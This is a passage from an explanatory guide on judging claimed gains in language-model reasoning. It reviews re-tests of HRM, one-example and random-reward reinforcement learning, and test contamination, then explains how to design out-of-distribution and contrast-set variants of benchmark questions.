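They accept that the objection is valid and make two replies. First, benchmarks normally rest on the assumption that test questions are strictly separate from the training data, and developers who abandon that assumption should say so openly. Second, even a model that interpolates perfectly between known examples may not match one that can handle truly new problems.

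The second reply needs evidence about how often people bring models problems unlike anything in the training data, which the half-split experiments don't provide. But the objection does depend on coverage. If the team's customers only ask questions from the 40 templates, a gain on those templates is what they need. If customers bring other problems, someone has to check whether the training covered those too, because a higher score on the 40 templates doesn't show that.

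## What happened when gains from small training sets were tested again

In 2025, researchers reported large gains from very little training data. One small model learned to solve grid puzzles from about 1,000 tasks, and another doubled its average mathematics score after training on a single problem. Other researchers then repeated the experiments with hidden or newly written questions, with different models, and with parts of the methods removed. They mostly reproduced the reported scores, but their results often didn't support the original explanations for the gains.

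### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks. The model had only 27 million parameters and had trained on about 1,000 tasks. The researchers credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module guides a fast working module.

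ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran HRM on 100 tasks that are not available online and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of these tasks and 2% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

The nine-point drop is weak evidence of overfitting. ARC Prize had never matched the public and hidden tasks for difficulty, and would have expected an overfitted model to fall to about 10% or lower. The drop could also be due to sampling error. With 400 public tasks and 100 hidden ones, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from −1 to 19 points.

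But the 32% measures a training recipe rather than a finished model's performance on new puzzles, because HRM had to train on the hidden tasks' example pairs before it could attempt those tasks. Its input is a single grid and a code that identifies the task, not the example pairs themselves. It learns which rule belongs to which code during training, so it can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on.

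Training on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks is fair, because every solver gets them and HRM's training data excluded the test answers. But it changes what "about 1,000 training tasks" means. The 960 tasks consisted of 400 official training tasks, 160 from a related benchmark, and the example pairs of all 400 evaluation tasks. HRM still scored 31% on the public set when ARC Prize trained it on only the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, so the other 560 tasks had added only ten of the 41 points.

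Even the 31% may include some learning shared between evaluation tasks. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task separately would give about 21%, the score of an earlier method that works this way, but didn't have time to check.

HRM's brain-inspired design mattered less than its developers thought. An untuned standard transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM while using less computation. Confirming a gap that small would require training with several seeds. Letting the model revise its answer made a bigger difference. One revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass.

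HRM's score therefore held up when it was tested again, and ARC Prize still called it impressive for such a small model. But the evidence no longer supported the idea that HRM had learned a general skill from 1,000 puzzles and applied it to new ones.

A smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, also depends on task codes. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ran a published copy on the 400 public evaluation tasks. It solved 40% with the correct codes. With the same grids but one blank code for every task, or random wrong codes, it solved none.

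The score of zero is less damning if this model, like HRM, sees a grid without the example pairs. The code would then be its only clue to the rule, and a person couldn't solve the puzzle without it either. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the code works like a key for looking up a stored program. They also write that the evaluation codes don't overlap with the training codes. That is hard to reconcile with the 40%, since a model could hardly use a code it had never trained on to look up a program. They may mean only that the evaluation codes differ from those of the official training tasks.

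The 40% also depends on repeated attempts. The official procedure gives the model 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a majority vote. With a single attempt at each original puzzle, the model scored 29.25%.

### Training on one example

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

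Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open mathematics model, using one problem. The problem was about wind pressure on a sail in one experiment and a circle through three points in another. They also trained on 1,209 problems and ran a control that rewarded any answer the scoring program could read, correct or not. The table gives accuracy in percent.

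| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 17.6 |
| Reward for readable answers only | 65.0 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 28.7 |
| Sail problem | 72.8 | 15.4 | 7.1 | 35.0 |
| Circle problem | 73.6 | 16.7 | 10.8 | 35.7 |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem, about a sail, worked about as well as training on 1,209. That problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, because before any training the model could usually do every step except the final cube root, and the reference answer for that step was slightly wrong (12.8, when the correct value is about 12.7).

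Most of the gain on MATH500 came from writing readable answers. Training on the circle problem raised the score by 37.6 points, 8.6 more than the control, which had no information about correctness. Before training, 60% of the model's responses to MATH500 had a final answer in the requested box, and about 40% ended in repetition. Few correct answers were missed because they were outside the box. A second model that looked for the right answer anywhere in each response found it in 35.8% of cases, almost the same as the official score.

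The remaining 8.6 points are too many to be explained by the choice of test questions, since the standard error on 500 questions is about two points. But Wang and colleagues chose these two problems after trying many. In their results for 14 problems used one at a time, the best MATH500 score ranges from 45.0% to 74.4% depending on the problem. Four problems gave between 64% and 66%, no better than rewarding readable answers. Wang and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its average score on the six tests, which inflates all the trained scores somewhat.

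They ran another control on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding the sail problem and a model-written solution to the prompt, without training, raised MATH500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem instead raised it to 79.2%, so prompting alone could produce most of the improvement.

The method also did much less for a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem alone raised its six-test average from 17.5% to 19.0%, close to the 19.8% it reached with all 1,209 problems, but both gains were small.

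### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of problems and rewarded answers at random, as if by coin toss, whether or not they were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 (the MATH500 above) rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

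Shao and colleagues also found that Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the alternatives changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The exam has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is less than one and a half questions.

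The proposed explanation was that training had brought out a habit the model already had. The untrained Qwen model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with uninformative rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, which supports the explanation.

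### How good the models were before training

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that much of the apparent progress came from measuring the starting models poorly. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one-example and random-reward papers. For each, they compared the reported baseline with the developer's official score or the standardised evaluations by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

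Most of the papers reported baselines well below the scores that the untrained models got under a better evaluation. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the untrained model's better-evaluated score. The random-reward paper reported a baseline of 49.4%, but the reference score for the same untrained model was 64.3%. Measured from the reference score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2.

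The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two scores come from different evaluations. A better prompt might have helped the trained models too, and some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt alone. Settling the size of the gain would require evaluating both models in the same way, with a setup that suits each.

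Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained model.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers the scorer could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short "math problem" label | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Placeholder text in the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Readability explains only part of this, since the share of readable answers rose by five points. The model seems to have performed unusually badly with its default prompt.

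Shao and colleagues answered the concern about baselines in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, without naming the critique. They wrote that their results held across several prompts, and they linked to their trained models so that others could test them. But in February 2026 they revised their abstract, which now ends with a warning that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Wang and colleagues' control for readable answers addresses much the same concern about their own paper.

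The team in the running example can use these controls too. Before attributing the six-point gain to its method, it should try several prompts on the original model and train one version with a reward only for readable answers. If that version also reaches 68%, the new method has improved only the format of the answers.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had been trained on the test. They gave each model the first 60% of each question and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of exact completions.

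| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On MATH-500, the Qwen mathematics model also correctly answered 53.6% of these truncated questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen models, it answered 2.0% correctly. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500 questions and answers.

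Memorisation alone doesn't explain the gain, though, since the untrained model had memorised the same material. Wu and colleagues argue that training made this material easier to retrieve. They also found that much of the gain came from adapting to the chat format. Without that format, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one.

To separate memory from ability, they wrote a program called RandomCalculation that generates arithmetic problems whose answers no model can have memorised. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate. They trained models on 700 five-step problems and tested them on another 300, and did the same with ten-step problems.

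The answers are often long decimals, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive. Wu and colleagues instead used

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1, and the reward falls as the absolute and relative errors grow.

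With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no improvement, and any gains faded on the ten-step problems. Reversing the rewards made performance collapse. Llama also improved with correct rewards, but never beat its own best of 16.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the random-reward gains. The experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It has no word problems, its reward is graded, and long decimal arithmetic leaves little room for a better choice of method. They also trained the models on this arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained with random rewards on ordinary mathematics would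 do on new problems. The AIME 2025 results come closer to that test and point in the same direction, but they cover only 30 questions.

Contamination also can't explain all of the one-example results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of the questions in MinervaMath, another of the six tests. Yet in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on the sail problem raised its MinervaMath score from 11.0% to 27.9%. Rewarding readable answers alone raised it to 24.3%, so format was again the main cause on this test.

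### Why random rewards do anything at all

Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO, the training algorithm. Clipping limits how far a word's probability can move between updates, for instance to between 80% and 120% of its old value. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average, though single runs sometimes improved a lot or got worse by chance. Someone who trained only one model without clipping could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

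Wu and colleagues give a simplified account of how clipping makes random rewards push training in a consistent direction. Random rewards tend to push a word's probability back up if it has fallen below the clipping band, and back down if it has risen above it. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the top of the band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push ever applies. For a word at 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the pushes balance. Training therefore favours words that the model already considered very likely.

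Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options that are equally good on average. A standard algorithm behaved as expected, but GRPO pushed the model towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start.

Whether such training improves a score depends on what the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues think the tendency that matters in Qwen is writing code, while Wu and colleagues think it is reciting answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

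Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that contamination is the main cause, and argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without it. They also point out that their training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data, and that others have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. That doesn't answer the objection when the gain is measured on MATH-500, because using uncontaminated training problems doesn't remove contamination from the test.

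More recent results weaken the case that the effect is peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a checkpoint of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a final line, accuracy on separate questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

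Random tokens and coin tosses can't teach a model mathematics, but they can teach it to respond to an instruction in the expected way. A gain of 48 points is therefore possible without any new mathematical knowledge. The result also shows that the earlier failures on Llama and OLMo don't extend to every checkpoint and training setup.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, treats the cause as an open question. It lists clipping, contamination and the general strength of the model as competing explanations, and notes that the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Each explanation may account for part of the gain. For someone judging a training method, the cause matters less than the size of the gain in the control. If rewards assigned by coin toss can add 21 points to a score, a 21-point gain from a new reward on the same model and test doesn't show that the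 new reward carries useful information.

### Rebuilt benchmarks

Older re-tests of whole benchmarks gave more reassuring results. They addressed a different worry, that years of research on one fixed test had produced models that did well only on that test.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, 2019) introduced the new version of ImageNet mentioned earlier, now called ImageNetV2. Scores fell, but the models kept their ranking, and a one-point lead on the old images became a lead of slightly more than one point on the new ones. The old scores had overestimated accuracy on new photographs, but the gains between models were real.

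Researchers at Scale AI did something similar for GSM8K in 2024. They had people write about 1,200 new grade-school maths problems of comparable difficulty, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Some model families scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K problems or similar ones. The leading models showed little sign of this, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

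Both results are now old, and neither tests a small training set. ImageNetV2 compares models that differ in many ways, and most of them were trained on over a million images. A stable ranking among such models doesn't guarantee that a six-point gain from one new training recipe will carry over to a new test set. Researchers have since used new editions of annual exams in a similar way to test mathematics models, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did with AIME 2025 in their re-evaluations.

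### Which gains survived, and which claims get re-tested

Gains held up best when the training gave the model information about correct answers and the new test involved the same kind of task. Correct rewards helped on newly generated arithmetic and on a new AIME exam, and HRM could learn hidden puzzles from their example pairs. Gains shrank most when a different prompt or a reward for readable answers could also produce them. Training on one example roughly matched training on 1,209, and the gains in both cases came largely from format, so the small size of a training set wasn't the problem in itself.

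These cases don't show how often small gains fail, because they are not a random sample. ARC Prize examined HRM because of its popularity, after posts about it had received more than four million views. Chandak and colleagues picked papers that had spread widely online. Surprising claims attract this kind of attention, and they are probably wrong more often than ordinary ones. A six-point gain on a derived test set may never be re-tested.

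Most of the reinforcement-learning cases rely on Qwen2.5 models from 2024 and the same few mathematics tests, so a quirk of that model family can affect the results of several papers. Spiesberger and colleagues used other tests in their experiments on semantic duplicates and found mixed results on transfer.

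## Choosing what an out-of-distribution variant should change

RandomCalculation was new, but it also differed from MATH-500 in other ways, so a different result on it could have several causes. A team building its own variant can avoid much of this ambiguity by deciding what to change before writing any questions.

### From the claim to the change

The team's claim, "our method improves mathematical reasoning", is too vague to test. A testable version would be that the method makes the model better at turning school-level word problems into the right calculations.

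Next, the team lists what has to stay the same for a test to be relevant to that claim. The questions still have to be short stories about quantities, the arithmetic should be about as hard, and the model should answer in the same format. The names, animals, numbers and author can all change, because the claim doesn't depend on them.

The last step is to pick one of these to change, preferably one for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. The whale template has only five possible answers, so a rival explanation is that training taught the model to choose among them. To test this, the variant could have four 30-centimetre remoras clinging to a 10-metre whale. The answer is then 12%, which isn't one of the five, so a model that chooses among them will get it wrong, probably by answering 10%. Replacing the whale with a ship wouldn't test this explanation, because the possible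 answers would stay the same.

### Which training data the test is "out of"

A test is out-of-distribution only relative to particular training data. Greek word problems are out-of-distribution for a model trained only on English ones, but not for one trained on Greek ones.

Hupkes and colleagues sort generalisation experiments by five questions:

- Why does the researcher want to know? The reason may be practical use, a comparison with human thinking, fairness, or whether the model solves the task as intended.
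- Which kind of generalisation is it? The test may involve new combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, or new tasks, languages or domains. It may also check robustness to accidental patterns in the training data.
- How do the data differ statistically?
- Did the difference arise naturally, or did someone create it by splitting or generating data?
- Between which stages of training and testing does the difference lie?

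The statistical question is which part of p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) changes, where x is a question and y is its answer. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't, so the model gets different questions but the correct answer to any given question stays the same. In a label shift, the same question has a new correct answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, and a model can't know which is meant unless the input mentions the product. Most of the variants in this section are covariate shifts.

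The question about stages matters because the team knows what its program generated for the extra training, but not what was in the original model's pretraining data. An old textbook may be out-of-distribution relative to the extra training data but well covered by the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for a difference from the training data that researchers claim without checking. In their review of 619 experiments, the share of assumed shifts had grown in recent years, which they attribute mainly to huge and often secret pretraining data.

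Even without knowing the pretraining data, the team can conclude that a repeatable gain on the textbook comes from the extra training, because the original and trained models share the same pretraining. The extra training may only have made remembered text easier to retrieve, however. To claim that the model solves problems that were not in its training data, the team needs questions written after the pretraining data were collected, or a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3.

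### Nine possible changes

The table lists changes roughly in order of distance from the training data.

| Change | What success rules out | What failure would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and names | Recall that depends on the exact text | The model relies on surface wording | A recipe memorised for the template still works |
| Numerical values | Recall of stored answers | The model stored answers, or can't calculate with these numbers | The recipe still works, and awkward numbers make the arithmetic harder |
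| Unseen entities or relations | Habits tied to particular things, such as "whale means 10%" | Training taught associations with those things, not a method | Pretraining may have covered them anyway |
| Unseen templates | One stored recipe per template | The gain belongs to the trained templates | The generator's other habits remain |
| Longer or deeper problems | A method that works only up to the trained length | The method doesn't extend, or small errors add up | Longer problems are harder even with a sound method |
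| New combinations of known steps | One stored recipe per whole problem | The model learned sequences, not separate steps | Someone has to show that the model knows each step alone |
| A changed solution method | Automatic use of the familiar method | The model recognises the question and applies the old solution | The new method may be harder, or one the model never learned |
| A new source or later date | Habits of one source, and leaked questions if the date is late enough | The gain belongs to the source | Many things change at once, so the cause of a failure is unclear |
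| A new domain | A skill confined to one subject | The skill doesn't reach the new subject | The claim may not cover that subject, which may also need other knowledge |

The order is only rough, because a variant that is more similar to the original can be less familiar to the model. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023; not the RandomCalculation team) tested language models on two-digit addition in unusual number bases. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. On retuned guitars, however, GPT-4 generally got worse at placing chords as the tuning moved further from standard. Wu, Qiu and colleagues claim only that their conditions are less common than the usual ones, not that the models had never seen them.

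Testing several changes in order can show where a gain disappears. Suppose the six-point gain stays at six with new numbers, drops to five with new templates from the same program, and falls to one on problems from a textbook. The models have then learned more than a method for each template, but most of the gain depends on something peculiar to the program. From the textbook result alone, the team couldn't tell whether the models had just memorised the templates.

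### Hold-out splits in three studies

A team can sometimes build a variant without writing new questions, by keeping every question with some property out of training and testing on those. Hupkes and colleagues describe this as choosing a property τ (such as length) and a rule that assigns each item to training or testing according to τ. A random split doesn't depend on such properties, so the training and test sets have about the same mix of them.

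*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) uses a dataset with six splits. Each question gives a fact and a second statement, and the model classifies the second statement as following from the fact (entailment) or contradicting it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The table shows the accuracy of a small Llama model.

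| Split | What is new in the test half | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iid | Nothing (a random split) | 65.2% |
| entity_disjoint_drop | No entities from the training half | 68.1% |
| entity_disjoint_generate | Entirely new entity names | 49.9% |
| pair_disjoint | New pairings of entities and relations | 49.8% |
| property_disjoint | New relations | 99.5% |
| length_ood | Two-step reasoning, after one-step training questions | 99.5% |

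The model almost always answered "entailment". It got none of the 4,957 contradictions right and missed only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments. Its accuracy on each split is therefore almost exactly the share of entailments in that split, which must be about half in the two "hard" splits and nearly all in the two "easy" ones. Yuan and Vlachos read the results as near-perfect performance on longer chains and new relations, and a weakness with new entities and pairings, but the differences come from the mix of labels rather than from generalisation. Keeping that mix the same across splits, or reporting accuracy separately for each label, would have prevented the confusion.

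The test also used the released version of Llama with a prompt, so the model had apparently never been trained on the dataset's training half. The six splits test generalisation only if the model has been trained on that half.

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data completely by training small models from scratch. The models evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model could read all of its previous working, while the other, a recursive model, saw only the subproblem it was solving. Both were trained on problems whose working took up to 595 tokens (the units of text that models read), and the test included problems with longer working.

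| Length of working, as a multiple of the 595-token limit | Model that reads all its working | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 (new questions within the limit) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The first row is the control, where both models had learned the task almost perfectly within the limit, so a general weakness at evaluating expressions doesn't explain the collapse beyond it. Yang and colleagues measured the length of the working rather than the question because a short expression can take many steps to evaluate. For the same reason, the team should count the steps in a solution rather than the words in the story.

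Even this split changed more than one thing, because some of the longest problems contained single subproblems longer than any in training. When Yang and colleagues removed those problems from the last group, the recursive model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0%. In a separate split by depth (how many subproblems are open at once), with a limit of 10, no test problem had an overlong subproblem.

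They also planted shortcuts to find out what the first model had learned. In one experiment, a number that appeared deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training, but not in the test. The model that read all its working scored 100% on new questions where the shortcut still worked and 7% where it didn't, and 92.7% of its test answers were the shortcut number. The recursive model, which couldn't see that number when it gave the final answer, scored 87.3%. The wrong answers show which rule the first model was using, which a low score alone would not. If the models answer 10% to the 12% whale problem, that would likewise show which rule they were using.

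In leave-one-family-out testing, researchers divide the tasks into families, train on all but one, and test on the one they left out, usually repeating this so that each family is left out once. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, used three families, about relations between entities, the state of a computer program, and proofs. They fitted a compact code for a model's internal states on two families and tested it on the third without refitting. They also held out 4 of the 20 operations in each family, 2 of 6 groups of templates, and combinations of two or three operations. Results deteriorated least on unseen operations, more on unseen combinations and templates, and most on a new family. This order matches the table of changes, although the study measured how well the code described a model, not how many questions the model answered correctly.

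They kept all questions from the same starting situation on the same side of the split. The test will cover unseen templates only if the team does the same with all five questions from each template.

The team could sort its 40 templates into five families by topic, such as percentages and speeds, and leave out one family at a time during training. With three seeds for each family left out, this would take 15 training runs. The results would show whether the gain extends to new topics, but every question would still come from the same program.

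### Edits that should change the answer, and edits that shouldn't

A model that has memorised the answer to a problem can pass many variants that keep the same answer. Suppose a problem asks for the combined length of four 25-centimetre remoras as a percentage of the length of the 10-metre whale they cling to. A model that memorised 10% will still be right if the whale becomes a ship or the remoras' lengths are given in millimetres. It will fail only if an edit changes the answer, for instance if one remora swims away and the answer becomes 7.5%.

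Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned such edits into a general method. They ask a benchmark's creators to edit some of its test questions slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. In one example, a caption correctly says that two chow dogs face each other in one of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the caption false. A model that relies on patterns in the wording will tend to repeat the old answer, because nearly all the words are the same. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and performance fell by up to 25% on some of them. For many of the datasets, making roughly 1,000 questions took one person about a week.

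In their notation, a contrast set for a question x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the correct answer to the edited question x′, d measures how much the two questions differ, and ε is a small limit. Usually y′ differs from the original answer y. In practice, experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every question in it right. This makes the score depend on the size of the set. A model with an independent 90% chance on each question is consistent on 81% of sets of two but only 59% of sets of five, so consistency scores are comparable only for sets of equal size.

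Adversarial examples are nearly the opposite, edits that change the model's answer but not the correct answer. They reveal oversensitivity, as when a model solves a problem about a whale but fails the same problem about a ship.

Tests that contain only answer-changing edits can miss a bias towards one answer. If every edit turns a true caption into a false one, a model that always answers "false" gets all the edited captions right. Yuan and Vlachos found such a bias when they tried to fix their Llama model's failure to recognise contradictions by steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. When they steered the model only on contradiction questions, its accuracy on them rose from 0 to 100%. They then steered it on 500 questions from rules it already handled well, where the correct answer was always "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model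 now labelled 298 of them contradictions. Steering had pushed the model towards one answer without improving its logic, and testing it on more contradiction questions would not have revealed this.

The same requirement applies to methods. If only the numbers change, the answer is new but the old calculation still works, so a model that has memorised it will pass these same-method variants. A changed-method variant could be to find how many more remoras would have to join the four to cover half the whale's length. The answer is 16, but a model that applies the old calculation will get 10%. A test needs both kinds of variant, and the benchmark MATH-Perturb, covered in the next section, has both.

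Counterfactual tasks, which Wu and colleagues introduced, keep the general procedure but change a rule behind it. In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, where counting goes from 8 straight to 10, 5 + 6 is 12, so we write 2, carry 1 and get 82. Someone who understands carrying can do both, but someone who has memorised sums will say 81. Wu and colleagues write the correct answer as f_w(x), where f is the task, x is the question, which ordinary tests change, and w is the set of rules, which counterfactual tasks change.

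This would be an unfair label shift if the model didn't know the rule had changed, so the prompt states the rule. Wu and colleagues also check whether the model understands the rule by asking a simpler question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. If a model passes this check but fails the addition, it is less likely that it failed because it misunderstood the prompt.

They built 11 such tasks, including programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did better than chance but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. In some arithmetic tests, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current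 ones, but the design doesn't depend on the model.

Wu and colleagues accept that their results resemble the familiar gap between training and test scores, but argue that a learner with a general concept of addition should be able to apply it in a base it has seen less often. They also found that models with higher scores on the ordinary tasks usually scored higher on the counterfactual ones. Ordinary scores therefore contain some information about transferable ability.

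### Typical questions or likely failures

Researchers disagree about whether a test should resemble the questions a model will get in use or be designed to expose its weaknesses. As Hupkes and colleagues recount, Gorman and Bedrick found in 2019 that models did much worse on new random splits than on the standard split the field had been reusing. In 2021, Søgaard and others argued for going beyond random splits, for example by putting all the long sentences in the test set or making the training and test sets as different as possible. A review by Dhar and colleagues, including Søgaard, concludes that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

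The two kinds of test support different claims. Suppose the model always gets a certain kind of question wrong, and 2% of customers' questions are of that kind, which lowers its accuracy in use by two points. A representative test of 200 questions would contain about four of them, too few to reveal the pattern. A test made up of 200 such questions would reveal it, but the score of zero couldn't be used to estimate how often customers get a right answer.

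To claim that customers will see a six-point improvement, the team should sample real customer questions in their usual proportions. A random split of the template questions represents only the questions the program generates. To claim that the models have learned percentages rather than five answers, the team should use questions designed to separate the two, however rare they are in practice. To claim that the model works for everyone, the team should report the accuracy for each group of users, including the lowest.

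Researchers often use tests that don't match their claims. Hupkes and colleagues found that more than 20% of the studies with a practical motive used artificially split or entirely generated data, and they question how much we can learn about practical use from such studies.

Probing tests also can't prove that a model is sound. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every possible edit. A model that passes may still rely on an untested shortcut.

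Questions for a test meant to expose weaknesses shouldn't be chosen by one model's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model while writing the edits, beyond a few early trials, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. This can severely bias a measured gain. Suppose the team keeps only the 76 questions that the original model got wrong. The original therefore scores zero. If its answers vary between runs, it would probably get some of those questions right on a second attempt, so even an identical copy with no further training would seem to have improved.

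## Building the variants and checking their answers

Once the team knows what its variant should change, it has to write the questions. Most of the work goes into making sure that each new question has one correct answer and that the answer key contains it, because a wrong key lowers scores in the same way as a failure to generalise. A sensible order of work is:

1. Draw the source questions at random from the benchmark, so that they aren't just the ones that are easy to edit.
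2. Turn each question into a template, or edit it by hand.
3. Set a range of values for each blank, with conditions such as whole-number answers.
4. Compute every answer without relying on the template's own formula.
5. Have a second person or a solver program answer the finished questions without seeing the key.
6. Repair or remove questions that have more than one reasonable reading.
7. Measure how close each variant is to its original.
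8. Fix the set before scoring any model on it.

### One question worked through

An example question is "Three pens cost 6 euros; what do seven cost?" One pen costs 2 euros, so seven cost 14. The table gives four variants of this question.

| Variant | Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | Four pens cost 12 euros; what do nine cost? | 27 | Whether the model has only stored the answer 14 |
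| Changed method | Three pens cost 6 euros and every pen after the third is half price; what do seven cost? | 10 | Whether the model notices that the old calculation no longer works |
| Irrelevant clause | Three pens cost 6 euros and every pen after the third is dark blue; what do seven cost? | 14 | Whether the model can leave out information it doesn't need |
| Longer chain | Three pens cost 6 euros and a notebook costs as much as two pens; what do seven pens and three notebooks cost? | 26 | Whether the model can keep track of more steps |

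The half-price and dark-blue questions differ by only two words. A model that ignores every added clause gets the dark-blue question right and the half-price question wrong. The pair also controls for length, since both questions add the same number of words to the original.

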